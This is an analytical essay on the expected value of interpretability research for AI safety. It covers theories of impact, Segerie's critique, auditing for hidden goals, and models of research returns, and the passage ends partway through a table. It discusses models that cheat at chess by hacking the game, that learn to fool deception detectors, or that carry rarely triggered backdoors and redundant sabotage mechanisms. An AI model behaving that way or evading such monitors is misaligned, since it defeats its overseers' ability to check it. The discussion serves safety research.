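Amodei's scanner is one of many proposals. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which collects about twenty theories of how the research could lead to a benefit. In some, interpretability helps other researchers learn why a model gave a bad answer or how its successors are likely to behave. In others, developers use it to check a finished model before release, change how they train it, or gain knowledge from a model without deploying it. Many of the theories depend on persuading people. Regulators could demand better checks, rival companies could inspect each other's models and trust each other more, and a clear example of a deceptive model could convince governments to slow AI development.

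A small discussion group rated the theories out of ten. It gave the highest score to the theory that interpretability speeds up other alignment research, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general. Trust between developers came last. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously, and they are better evidence of what attracted researchers in 2022 than of what the work is worth. The length of the list also doesn't show that the total value is high, because several theories would fail together if audits failed. Regulation and trust between rivals, for example, both depend on audits that work.

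### How much understanding each benefit needs

Researchers who are enthusiastic about the field don't always have a specific plan. *Impact stories for model internals*, inspired by Nanda's list, grew out of a 2023 workshop session meant to help them work out what they were aiming for. The table gives the aim of each of seven routes, roughly in order of how much understanding they need.

| Route | Understanding needed | What must happen before anyone benefits |
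|---|---|---|
| Monitoring during use | A signal that tracks one known kind of misbehaviour | The developer runs the detector on real conversations and acts on its alarms |
| Diagnosing bad behaviour | The cause of one observed action | The developer changes the training or the instructions |
| Extracting scientific knowledge | The part of the model that contains an unknown pattern | Scientists turn the pattern into a hypothesis and confirm it |
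| Repairing models | The mechanism behind a fault, and what else depends on it | The repair works on new inputs and leaves useful abilities intact |
| Detecting hidden goals | Enough to recognise a goal that the model doesn't reveal | The evidence convinces people who can stop the release |
| Predicting how training generalises | Principles that apply to many models | Developers choose a different training method because of the prediction |
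| Auditing before release | A few warning signs, or nearly the whole model if the aim is proof of safety | The developer fixes or withholds a model that fails, and rivals don't release a similar one |

A linear probe may be enough for monitoring. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda calls probes simple and boring but says they work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that steering, another simple technique, did better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests. The harder part may be acting on a probe's alarms. If a company handles 10 million conversations a day and its probe wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to examine 10,000 false alarms every day.

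Developers can diagnose something a model has already done without understanding the rest of the model. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* examines models that sometimes hack a game's software when they cannot win honestly, using chess and, as a simpler case, tic-tac-toe. The researchers wanted to know why the models cheat, because the remedy depends on the reason. A model that thought hacking was allowed may just need clearer instructions, but one that knew its developers would object and cheated anyway is a much more serious problem.

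Scientific discovery also requires understanding only part of the model, but that part has to contain something people don't already know. A protein model may have learned a real regularity in biology or a quirk of its training database. Researchers can't tell which from its activations alone, but they can test the pattern in a laboratory.

Repair is harder because features overlap. In the three-neuron example, subtracting the cat direction damaged the rain feature. Repair also can't add abilities that a network lacks. If an engineer removed the neurons behind the worst moves of a program that imitates average chess players, the program might play like a good amateur. Further removals wouldn't make it a world champion, so this kind of repair probably has diminishing returns.

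Developers could also build a detector into training and penalise the model whenever the detector finds deception, but the model may learn to fool the detector. Nanda preferred to keep such tools for a final audit, because a model that gets no feedback from them has little chance to learn to disguise its thoughts. In the discussion of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed, arguing that using the tools in training might stop a deceptive model from forming, whereas an audit only finds one that already exists. A developer can't get the full benefit of both uses from a single tool, because a clean result from a detector is weaker evidence of safety once the model has been trained against it.

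Amodei describes a practical test of finding hidden goals, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Their answers could be checked because the flaw had been planted, which isn't possible with an ordinary model. Even a correct finding may not persuade anyone. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from inside a model would be enough to convince other people that it is deceptive. A company that would lose money by withdrawing the model might insist on seeing it misbehave first.

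Before paying for a large training run, a developer would like to know whether rewarding a model for winning debates will make it persuasive only in debates or manipulative everywhere. One commenter on Nanda's list came to regard this kind of prediction as the most valuable use of interpretability. Researchers could find out whether a network learns a single goal that it always pursues or several goals that different situations trigger. An answer for one finished model won't be enough, because the developer needs general laws that apply to a model that doesn't exist yet.

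### Segerie's objections, tested on two routes

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) goes through Nanda's list and rejects most of it. His most general complaint is that any goal people pursue with interpretability can probably be achieved better without it. He admits that he worded his claims strongly to start a discussion, and he thinks some researchers should stay in the field. Several well-known researchers replied.

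Segerie criticises "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could look for hidden goals by listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. He argues that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. One that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. A feature for today's date has harmless uses, but it could also help a model work out what situation it is in. Segerie also thought it would be easier to read a model's written reasoning, because the first AI systems capable of a catastrophic plan would have to write out much of their thinking.

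Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on the difficulty of detecting deception from the inside, replied that the other methods are even harder. A model might not write down its deception in a form people recognise, and if developers penalise it for deceptive reasoning, it may learn to hide the deception better. Shah objected to judging the research by its present uses, because he sees it as a bet on new abilities that other safety methods could use. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue against each other, and each might one day criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments.

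Segerie's point still holds up that a list of features is of little use without an account of what the model does with each one, which takes far more work to produce. His confidence in written reasoning looks less justified now, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can work out a lot without writing it down.

Segerie objects to the prediction route because interpretability usually explains a surprise after someone has discovered it by other means. Nanda's example of this route was the circuit that lets models continue repeated strings. Models acquire this ability quite suddenly during training, which suggests that larger models might gain other abilities suddenly too. Segerie points out that ordinary tests could show the jump, since a researcher can give the model a random sequence twice and measure how well it predicts the second copy. Looking inside the model showed only that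 the circuit appeared at the same time. He makes the same point about grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that nobody can foresee all the uses of a big breakthrough, just as people couldn't have listed the applications of electricity before they knew what it was. He considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and he thinks that is reason enough to pursue it. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, and he has a point, because it would support almost any basic research. It also isn't a way to decide how many people should work in the field. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

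A more specific reply concerned a network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict the next move. Most theories of how networks learn would not have predicted this, and good predictions alone don't show that a network represents the board. Looking inside therefore led to a real discovery, but one about a network that had already been trained. To answer Segerie fully, researchers would have to use a mechanism found in one model to predict how a later model will behave before anyone trains it.

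Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct and that he had become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Many interpretability researchers have since become less optimistic about sparse autoencoders.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism would be worth much more than finding one. An audit that finds one reveals a single fault in a single model. The developer still has to fix it without knowing whether there are others, and if the developer withholds the model instead, a rival may release a similar one, as Shah pointed out. He added that if an audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. But nobody could know that before the audit. With a proof of safety, a developer could use the model for sensitive work that would otherwise be too risky. A year later, Shah wrote that he had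 understated the value of auditing, because companies may feel less pressure to race a competitor if they know it audits its models deeply.

Auditors can be good at finding dangerous models and still be unable to rule danger out. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous hidden goal. The auditors catch 60 of these and raise no false alarms. The other 940 models pass, and 40 of them are dangerous, so a model that has passed still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. If the auditors caught 95 of the 100, the chance would be 0.55%. In general it is

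*p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)*

where *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous before the audit and *s* is the share of dangerous models that auditors catch. To rule danger out, *s* has to be very close to 1, and people need good reason to believe that it is. Nanda doubts that current research will achieve this for superintelligent systems, with interpretability or anything else. One reason is the lack of a ground truth against which to compare the results.

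Redundancy is one obstacle to a proof. To test whether part of a network causes some behaviour, researchers often switch it off and see whether the behaviour stops. Suppose a model has two mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to make it sabotage its work. When researchers switch off A, B keeps the sabotage going, so A looks irrelevant. When they restore A and switch off B, B looks irrelevant too. They would have to switch off both at once to see the effect, and a network with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Shah mentions that language models often have several algorithms for a task, at different strengths and spread across the network. Redundancy also makes repairs unreliable. If the sabotage is too rare to appear in tests, researchers who find and remove A may believe they have fixed the model while B remains.

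Any unexplained remainder can also defeat a proof. An explanation could reproduce 99.9% of a model's predictive performance on ordinary text and still omit a mechanism that activates on one text in a million, perhaps triggered by a particular date or password, because that mechanism has almost no effect on average performance. An average score measures how well people understand a model's usual behavior, but the worry about deception is mainly about rare behavior.

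Some dangerous models may not contain a harmful plan. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had the opportunity to seize power might have no plan for doing so, but could make one when the opportunity came. The plan could also be outside the network. If a model has a harmless circuit for following written instructions and then reads a file of harmful instructions, auditors who study only the network will find nothing wrong.

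If ambitious interpretability succeeded, it would deal with some of these problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says the explanation might be as explicit as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. But in the discussion of Segerie's post, one researcher estimated that an adequate explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. No auditor could read that, so AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and people would need reasons to trust those systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. But Nanda, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, also says he doesn't want people to give up on interpretability, because although it can't guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, nothing else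 can either.

He recommends treating interpretability as one layer among several imperfect defences. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the other layers. Suppose a company has two black-box tests that each miss 40% of dangerous models. If models that recognise one test also recognise the other, both tests miss the same models, and together they still miss 40%. A white-box method that also misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, would cut this to 16%, so even a mediocre method can be worth having.

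### Faster progress in AI capabilities

Knowledge that makes models safer could also make them more capable. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses an example, a December 2022 paper on a design called Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3). In a standard language model, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. H3 uses a different method, and its work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Its designers wanted it to recall associations from earlier in a text as well as attention does, and they drew on Anthropic's study of the repeated-string circuit to explain how attention does this. The designers of Hyena, a later design that built on H3, also credited interpretability research.

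According to the case study, neither design was likely to speed up AI much. But Mamba built on H3, and companies including AI21 and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. It's hard to know how much credit interpretability deserves for this, because H3's designers might have reached the same idea without Anthropic's study.

One commenter on the case study knows of no real gains in capability from interpretability, and certainly none that lasted as models grew. Another says the same is true of gains in alignment. This second commenter expects most new insights to benefit capabilities, because making models more capable is easier than making them safe and more people work on it. Someone else replied that if capabilities are easy to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more adds little, while a single workable method for alignment could be worth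 a great deal if nobody has one.

In a calculation, this harm is a cost to subtract from the benefit:

*cost = q × t × c*

Here *q* is the chance that capability researchers would not have found the insight anyway, *t* is the number of days by which it brings dangerous AI closer, and *c* is the value of one more day to prepare. Suppose an insight has a safety value of 10 units, *q* is 0.2, *t* is 30 and *c* is 0.5. The harm is 0.2 × 30 × 0.5 = 3 units, so publishing is worth 7. Sharing the insight only with safety teams might keep 6 units of the benefit and do a tenth of the harm, for a net value of 5.7, so publishing is better. But if the insight would bring dangerous AI 90 days closer, publishing is worth only 1 unit and private sharing is worth 5.1.

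The risk that a result will advance capabilities can thus be a reason to keep it private without being a reason to avoid the research. Secrecy has a serious drawback, because scientific fields progress largely through publication, and the case study's author was unsure which consideration should matter more. One commenter suggests choosing topics that are less useful for capabilities, such as how models represent values.

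### False assurance

Interpretability could also do harm by making people too confident. Segerie recalls spending five hours on the mechanics of small circuits and afterwards overestimating how much he understood. He also cites research that found most techniques for highlighting the pixels behind an image model's decision are misleading. He worries, too, about "safety washing", in which companies point to safety research to make their other work look responsible.

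The damage depends on how people use the results. In the earlier example, 10% of models are dangerous and auditors catch 60% of those. Suppose that releasing any model brings 20 units of benefit and that a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm. A reckless company would release every model without an audit, at an expected value of 20 − 100 = −80 units per model. With the audit, it releases only the 94% that pass, which brings 18.8 units of benefit and 40 units of expected harm, for a total of −21.2. The audit therefore improves the expected value by almost 59 units per model.

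A careful company refuses to release any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Without an audit it releases nothing, so the expected value is zero. If it wrongly believes that the auditors catch 95% of dangerous models, it will estimate that a model that passes has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous and release it, and the expected value falls to −21.2 units. Whether the same audit helps or harms depends on what the company would have done without it and how much the company overestimates it.

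Black-box testing carries the same risk as interpretability, since a model that behaves well only during the tests can also give its developers false confidence. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring how often auditors find planted flaws, as in Anthropic's exercise. They should treat the result as optimistic, though, because flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find.

### Talent drawn from better work

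Segerie also thought that interpretability attracted too many newcomers to AI safety. At ARENA, a training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research, a safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its other hackathons. According to Segerie, research placements in interpretability were so competitive that some rejected applicants lost motivation.

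An ARENA organiser replied that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering and teamwork. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. Segerie's figures show how popular interpretability was, but not what these people would otherwise have done, which a calculation would need to include.

Suppose ten recruits would each produce 5 units of value in interpretability or 8 in another area of AI safety. If four of them would otherwise have worked in that other area and six outside AI safety, they produce 50 units in interpretability while the other area loses 32, so AI safety gains 18. If eight would have worked in the other area, it loses 64 and AI safety loses 14 overall, even though all ten did useful work. Training programmes could roughly estimate which case is closer to the truth by asking applicants what they would do if they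 weren't accepted.

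## How can the expected value of further research be estimated?

To estimate what a project would gain overall, a funder can take its expected value and subtract the costs:

*E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … − C − A*

Each *v* is the value of an outcome, which is negative if the outcome is harmful, and each *p* is that outcome's probability. *C* is the direct cost, mostly salaries and computing. *A* is the opportunity cost, which here means the value of the best alternative minus its own direct cost. Without that subtraction, the salaries would be counted twice. If a project produces 12 units of value and costs 5, and the same team could have produced 9 units elsewhere for the same cost, then *A* is 9 − 5 = 4 and the project is worth 12 − 5 − 4 = 3 units.

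Those numbers, like the ones in the other worked examples below, are made up for illustration. Nobody has measured the real values for interpretability. The formula is still useful because it shows which numbers two people would have to disagree about in order to reach different conclusions.

### Total value and the value of one more grant

In an invented example, an ambitious programme has a 2% chance of producing 100 units of value, and a pragmatic one has a 60% chance of producing 5. Their expected values before costs are 0.02 × 100 = 2 units and 0.6 × 5 = 3 units. If both cost the same, a funder that can support only one should choose the pragmatic programme.

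Most funders, however, are deciding where to send the next grant when both programmes already exist. Suppose the grant would raise the ambitious programme's chance of success from 2% to 2.1%, or the pragmatic programme's from 60% to 61%. It would add 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units at the ambitious programme and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 at the pragmatic one. The ambitious programme therefore has the higher marginal value, despite its lower total value. Whether the grant is worth making at all depends on its costs. If they come to 0.07 units, including the opportunity cost, the grant would produce a net gain of 0.03 units at the ambitious programme and a net loss of 0.02 at the pragmatic one.

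This comparison depends on the grant raising the ambitious programme's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, from 2% to 2.1%. If the grant raised it to only 2.05%, the two options would tie, and at 2.02% the pragmatic programme would be clearly better. No forecaster can tell 2.02% from 2.1%. A team that succeeds in more than half of its projects soon has a record against which to check the 60% estimate, but an ambitious programme could fail for decades whether its chance was 2% or 0.2%. It may be easier to ask whether the grant would raise the ambitious programme's chance by at least a twentieth as many percentage points as the pragmatic programme's, since success at the ambitious programme is worth 20 times as much.

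### A logarithmic rule for research returns

One way to estimate what a grant adds is to look at how much work a field has already done. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studied research priorities at Oxford, proposed a rule of thumb for this. In a field with many dissimilar problems, according to Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, value grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested so far:

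*V = k ln(x)*

Here *x* is the total work to date, for instance in person-years, *k* is a constant that sets the scale, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of *x* adds the same value, and one more person-year adds about *k/x*. In a hypothetical field that has had 50 person-years of work, another 50 would add *k* ln(2), or about 0.693*k*. In a field that has had 500, another 50 would add *k* ln(1.1), or about 0.095*k*, which is about a seventh as much. The larger field would need another 500 person-years to gain 0.693*k*.

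Returns diminish because problems vary enormously in difficulty. If ten problems take one person-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 person-years on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. If a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the value of solving it, each group yields roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

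Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considered a field that works on every problem in parallel because it can't tell them apart. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, the return on an extra unit of effort after 1,000 units should be a fifth of what it was after 200, and in his model it was about a quarter. The rule became less accurate as the problems ran out. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. He doubts that this matters much in practice, because real fields usually find new questions as they answer old ones.

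Under this rule, a field whose resources grow exponentially produces results at a steady rate. For example, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety grew by 26% a year. A field whose total effort grew at that rate would gain *k* ln(1.26), or about 0.23*k*, every year, even though the value of one more person-year would fall by about a fifth each year. Interpretability research can therefore produce a steady flow of results even if its returns are diminishing sharply.

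### One problem of unknown difficulty

Ambitious interpretability may be closer to a single hard problem than to a collection of separate ones. Cotton-Barratt treats this case by assuming that a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. If it lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, and each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to reach it, the chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* is

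*ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully explaining a large model will take between 100 and 100,000 person-years. Suppose also that the chance of succeeding within 1,000 person-years is one in three, and that the next 1,000 add another 10 percentage points.

Now suppose the field has spent its first 1,000 person-years and failed. The threshold must then lie between 1,000 and 100,000, and the chance that the next 1,000 person-years will succeed rises to 15%. Failure raises this estimate because the calculation assumes that a solution exists. If the initial estimate had included a 50% chance that the problem was impossible, the failure would raise that chance to 60%, and the next 1,000 person-years would have only a 6% chance of success. Two people can therefore disagree about what to do after the same failure because they started with different views of whether the goal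 is achievable.

### Where the rule breaks down

Some work brings no benefit until it reaches a threshold. For example, raising a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million does nothing to stop a disease if that requires billions of doses. Interpretability could have similar thresholds. If a regulator accepts only audits that catch at least 95% of dangerous models, improving an audit's detection rate from 60% to 90% may not affect any release decisions, but a further improvement to 95% could affect all of them.

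Cotton-Barratt's argument also requires that no single discovery be worth far more than the next best. If there is such a breakthrough, the field's returns stay low for years and then jump, and a smooth curve fitted to the early years can't predict the jump.

The assumption that problems are separate fails when they share tools. Suppose each problem takes 10 units of effort to solve, and a tool that takes 50 units to build would halve that. After 50 units, a field that builds the tool first has solved nothing, while one that doesn't has solved five problems. After 100 units both have solved ten, and after 200 the field with the tool has solved 30 and the other 20. These numbers are invented, but public dictionaries of features are meant to work this way.

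Routine work may not have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to clear rubbish from a yard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount cleared. Automated labelling of features is probably similar, since the second million labels cost about as much as the first.

The rule is also less reliable for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, 50 person-years added to 500 would achieve 37% as much as 50 added to 50, compared with 14% under the logarithmic rule. Interpretability is young enough that the square root may be the better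 guide, although a count of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

### Evidence from other fields

Economists have measured how research productivity changes in older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. Their best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. A doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher has become about 94% less productive. Bloom and colleagues report falling productivity everywhere they looked, in data on industries, products and firms. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their findings and complementary evidence, and describes the same pattern across varied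 technologies.

The size of the decline depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a constant percentage improvement should be the benchmark. Over 40 years, 20 doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. The next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors as the first and takes 18 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors added, each researcher is about 58,000 times as productive as before. Interpretability has the same problem, because the number of features explained and the number of dangerous models caught could move in different directions.

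Medicine shows a similar pattern, with new drugs as a more natural unit of output. The number approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially, which is what the logarithmic rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt notes, however, that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

He also shows how to estimate *k* from a field's past. If spending on medical research rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Interpretability has no agreed measure of benefit comparable to healthy life expectancy, so nobody can yet do this calculation for it.

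The evidence from chips and drugs is a reason to expect that interpretability, too, will need more effort for each advance as it matures, but it is little help in predicting how soon or how fast the effort will rise. Research can still be worth doing when each advance takes more effort. Chip companies kept hiring because each doubling was still worth more to them than the larger teams cost.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

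Grantmakers who compare whole fields often split the marginal value into three factors. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* defines them so that their product is the value of one more unit of resources:

- Importance is the value gained for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit increases the resources.

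In a hypothetical example, solving each percentage point of the problem is worth 10 units, and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem. If the field has 200 people, one more person increases its resources by 0.5% and adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 units. If the field had 400 people and the other factors were the same, one more person would add 0.125 units.

The product is always correct because the definitions make the percentages cancel. But going from 200 people to 400 also requires assuming that tractability stays the same as the field grows, which is another form of the logarithmic rule. People who conclude that a field must have high returns because it is "neglected" have usually made this assumption without noticing.

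Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derives a formula that gives it a numerical meaning. A simple version puts the expected benefit of one more dollar at

*pB / (R ln(y/z))*

where *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, *z* is all spending so far, and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*. As an example, Cotton-Barratt took nuclear fusion to be worth $1,000 billion a year, with $5 billion of yearly spending and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the effort so far. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

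The benefit of solving interpretability is the most speculative input, so it may be better to calculate how large it must be to justify more research. If the field spends $100 million a year and has a 10% chance of success within 100 times the effort so far (both figures are invented), an extra dollar breaks even when a solution is worth $4.6 billion a year. If the field needed 10,000 times the effort instead, the required benefit would only double, to $9.2 billion, because the formula uses the logarithm of that ratio. If the range stayed at 100 times but the chance of success fell to 1%, the required benefit would rise tenfold, to $46 billion. Whether a full explanation is possible at all therefore matters more to this estimate than whether it takes 100 or 10,000 times as much work. The formula also assumes that the solution arrives all at once and that other funders don't change their plans,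 and neither is likely to be exactly true.

Surveys are another source of estimates. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated importance by how likely work in an area was to reduce harms significantly, and tractability by whether $10 million could bring significant progress. Tying tractability to a sum of money makes the answers easier to compare. But a score of 5 needn't mean five times as much as a score of 1. Multiplying the two scores also limits the gap between areas to a factor of 25, and the real gap could be far larger. The survey encouraged experts to rate only areas they knew well. This makes the ratings better informed, but many people who know an area well have chosen to work in it and may overrate it.

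### When a few projects produce most of the value

Payoffs are heavy-tailed when a few very large successes account for most of the total. If 90 of 100 research projects produce nothing, nine produce 10 units of value each and one produces 1,000, the average is 10.9 units per project, even though the typical project produces nothing. The largest success accounts for 92% of the total.

A funder who reviews 20 of these projects at random has an 80% chance of missing the one big success. The others average 0.9 units, so the funder would probably underestimate the field's value by a factor of about 12. Someone who hears only about the big success will overestimate it. If the returns to interpretability research are similarly skewed, its record so far could make it look either more or less valuable than it is, and a dozen modest papers would add little evidence.

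Heavy tails also allow a guess about a tiny probability to determine the whole estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units has an expected value of 10 units, more than either programme in the first example. If the real chance is one in ten million, the expected value is 1 unit. Evidence is unlikely to distinguish between these two probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that people should follow expected value at all when the chances are so small. The case for ambitious interpretability can be made without such small probabilities. A 2% chance of success is well within the normal range for scientific research, and an argument is weaker if it fails at 2% and works only with a much smaller chance of a much larger payoff.

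### Results that arrive too late

An explanation of how a model works is worth much less if it arrives after a company has made the decision it could have informed. Estimates can account for this by multiplying the value of each result by the chance that it arrives in time. If the risk that the important decisions will be made before the result arrives is a constant *h* per year, a result that takes *t* years keeps a fraction (1 − *h*)*ᵗ* of its value.

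Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ambitious programme would take ten years to produce results, the pragmatic programme would take two, and *h* is 10%. The ambitious results then keep 35% of their value and the pragmatic ones 81%. The grant to the ambitious programme falls in value from 0.1 units to 0.035, and the grant to the pragmatic programme falls from 0.05 to 0.041, which makes the pragmatic programme the better choice. The two grants tie when *h* is about 8.3%, so the ambitious programme is still the better choice for a funder who expects a lower *h*. The right value of *h* depends on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which vary widely.

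This differs from the discounting economists apply to money. At an interest rate of 3%, the ambitious results would still have 74% of their value after ten years, so the ranking wouldn't change.

Most research would eventually happen without any particular grant, so a grant often just brings the results sooner. If a field spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million brings its results forward by about a hundredth of a year, or 3.65 days. For a new drug, this would mean 3.65 more days of benefit. For a safety tool with an unknown deadline, the extra money helps only if the deadline falls within those few days. If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any day in the next ten years and the tool is sure to arrive during that time, the chance of this is 0.1%. If meeting the deadline is worth 100 units, the extra money adds 0.1 units of expected value, the same as the ambitious grant in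 the first example.

### Paying to find out first

Research can also be valuable because it improves a later decision. Suppose a funder can support only one of the two programmes and learns that the ambitious programme's 2% chance of success combines a 20% chance that its approach is sound with a 10% chance of success if it is. If the approach is unsound, it can't work at all. The programme's expected value is still 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units, so without further information the funder chooses the pragmatic programme, which has an expected value of 3 units.

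Now suppose a test can show in advance whether the ambitious approach is sound. If it is, the funder supports it and expects 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. If it isn't, the funder supports the pragmatic programme and expects 3. Before the test, the expected value is

*0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 units*

The value of information is how much investigating a question first is expected to improve a decision. Here it is 4.4 − 3 = 1.4 units, so the funder should pay up to that much for the test. There is an 80% chance that the test won't change what the funder does, but the test is still worth almost half as much as the pragmatic programme.

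A test is worth nothing if no result could change the funder's decision. For example, if the most favourable result gave the ambitious programme a 2.5% chance of success, for an expected value of 2.5 units, the funder would choose the pragmatic programme whatever the result.

Real tests can be wrong. For example, researchers might try to explain a small model completely, but success wouldn't prove that the method works on a large one, and failure might be due to a bad choice of model. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, a positive result raises the chance that the ambitious approach is sound from 20% to only 50%. The approach is then worth 5 units, which is still enough to change the decision. The probability of a positive result is 32%, so the expected value with the test is 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 3 = 3.64 units. The test itself is therefore worth 0.64 units, less than half as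 much as a perfect one.

Delay reduces the value further. If a perfect test holds up both programmes for a year, and the delay has a 10% chance of making the results too late, the expected value falls from 4.4 to 3.96. The test is still worth 0.96 units, but a four-year test would leave the funder slightly worse off than choosing the pragmatic programme at once.

### Nanda's revised estimate

Neel Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, that his estimate had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". He still thinks it was worth trying to understand nearly everything important in a model, although he now considers that goal out of reach.

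Because he gave no numbers, nobody can tell whether his estimate of the field's expected value rose or fell when he gave up on the larger payoff. It rose only if the probability of success grew by a larger factor than the payoff shrank. Either of two invented cases would fit his words. If he moved from a 2% chance of 100 units to a 60% chance of 5, his estimate rose from 2 to 3. If he moved from a 10% chance of 100 to the same 60% chance of 5, it fell from 10 to 3.

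Even this comparison is too simple, because a field can have both kinds of success. A few years earlier, Nanda presumably thought that interpretability might be moderately useful even if it never explained a whole model. Suppose he then saw a 2% chance of 100 units and, separately, a 40% chance of 5, for an expected total of 4 units. If he now sees a 0.5% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 5, the total is 3.5. The expected value has fallen even though modest success has become much more likely, because the lower chance of the large payoff removes 1.5 units and the higher chance of the small one adds only 1.

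The revision also leaves open how much to spend. Nanda told listeners not to conclude that people should "massively scale down our investment". Wiblin, summarising the interview, reports that Nanda thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, and that AI safety as a whole receives far too little investment. These positions are consistent, because interpretability could lose some people to other alignment research and still recruit people who would otherwise work outside AI safety.

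## How much of a model has been explained, and does each further part cost more?

To tell whether returns are diminishing, researchers need a measure of how much of a model they have explained. They often use loss recovered, the share of a model's predictive performance that remains when they replace part of the model with a proposed explanation. A score of 98% can greatly overstate progress, because the missing 2% may contain most of what makes a modern model capable.

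### What loss recovered measures

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln(*p*), so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers average this over many tokens.

To test an SAE, they run the model up to the layer the SAE describes, swap the activations for the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers finish, and measure the loss. They then compare the result with the untouched model and with a baseline in which they have wiped out the layer's activations:

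*loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)*

*L* is the loss of the untouched model, *L₁* is the loss with the explanation in place, and *L₀* is the baseline loss. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the explanation recovers (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2) = 98% of the loss.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Setting a layer's activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any explanation looks good by comparison. Guessing each token only from how common it is in ordinary text, ignoring context, might give a loss of 7. Against this baseline, that would count as recovering 50% of the loss, although it doesn't explain how the model reads a sentence. The table scores one explanation, with a loss of 2.2, against three invented baselines.

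| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activations to zero | 12 | 98% |
| Guess from how common each token is | 7 | 96% |
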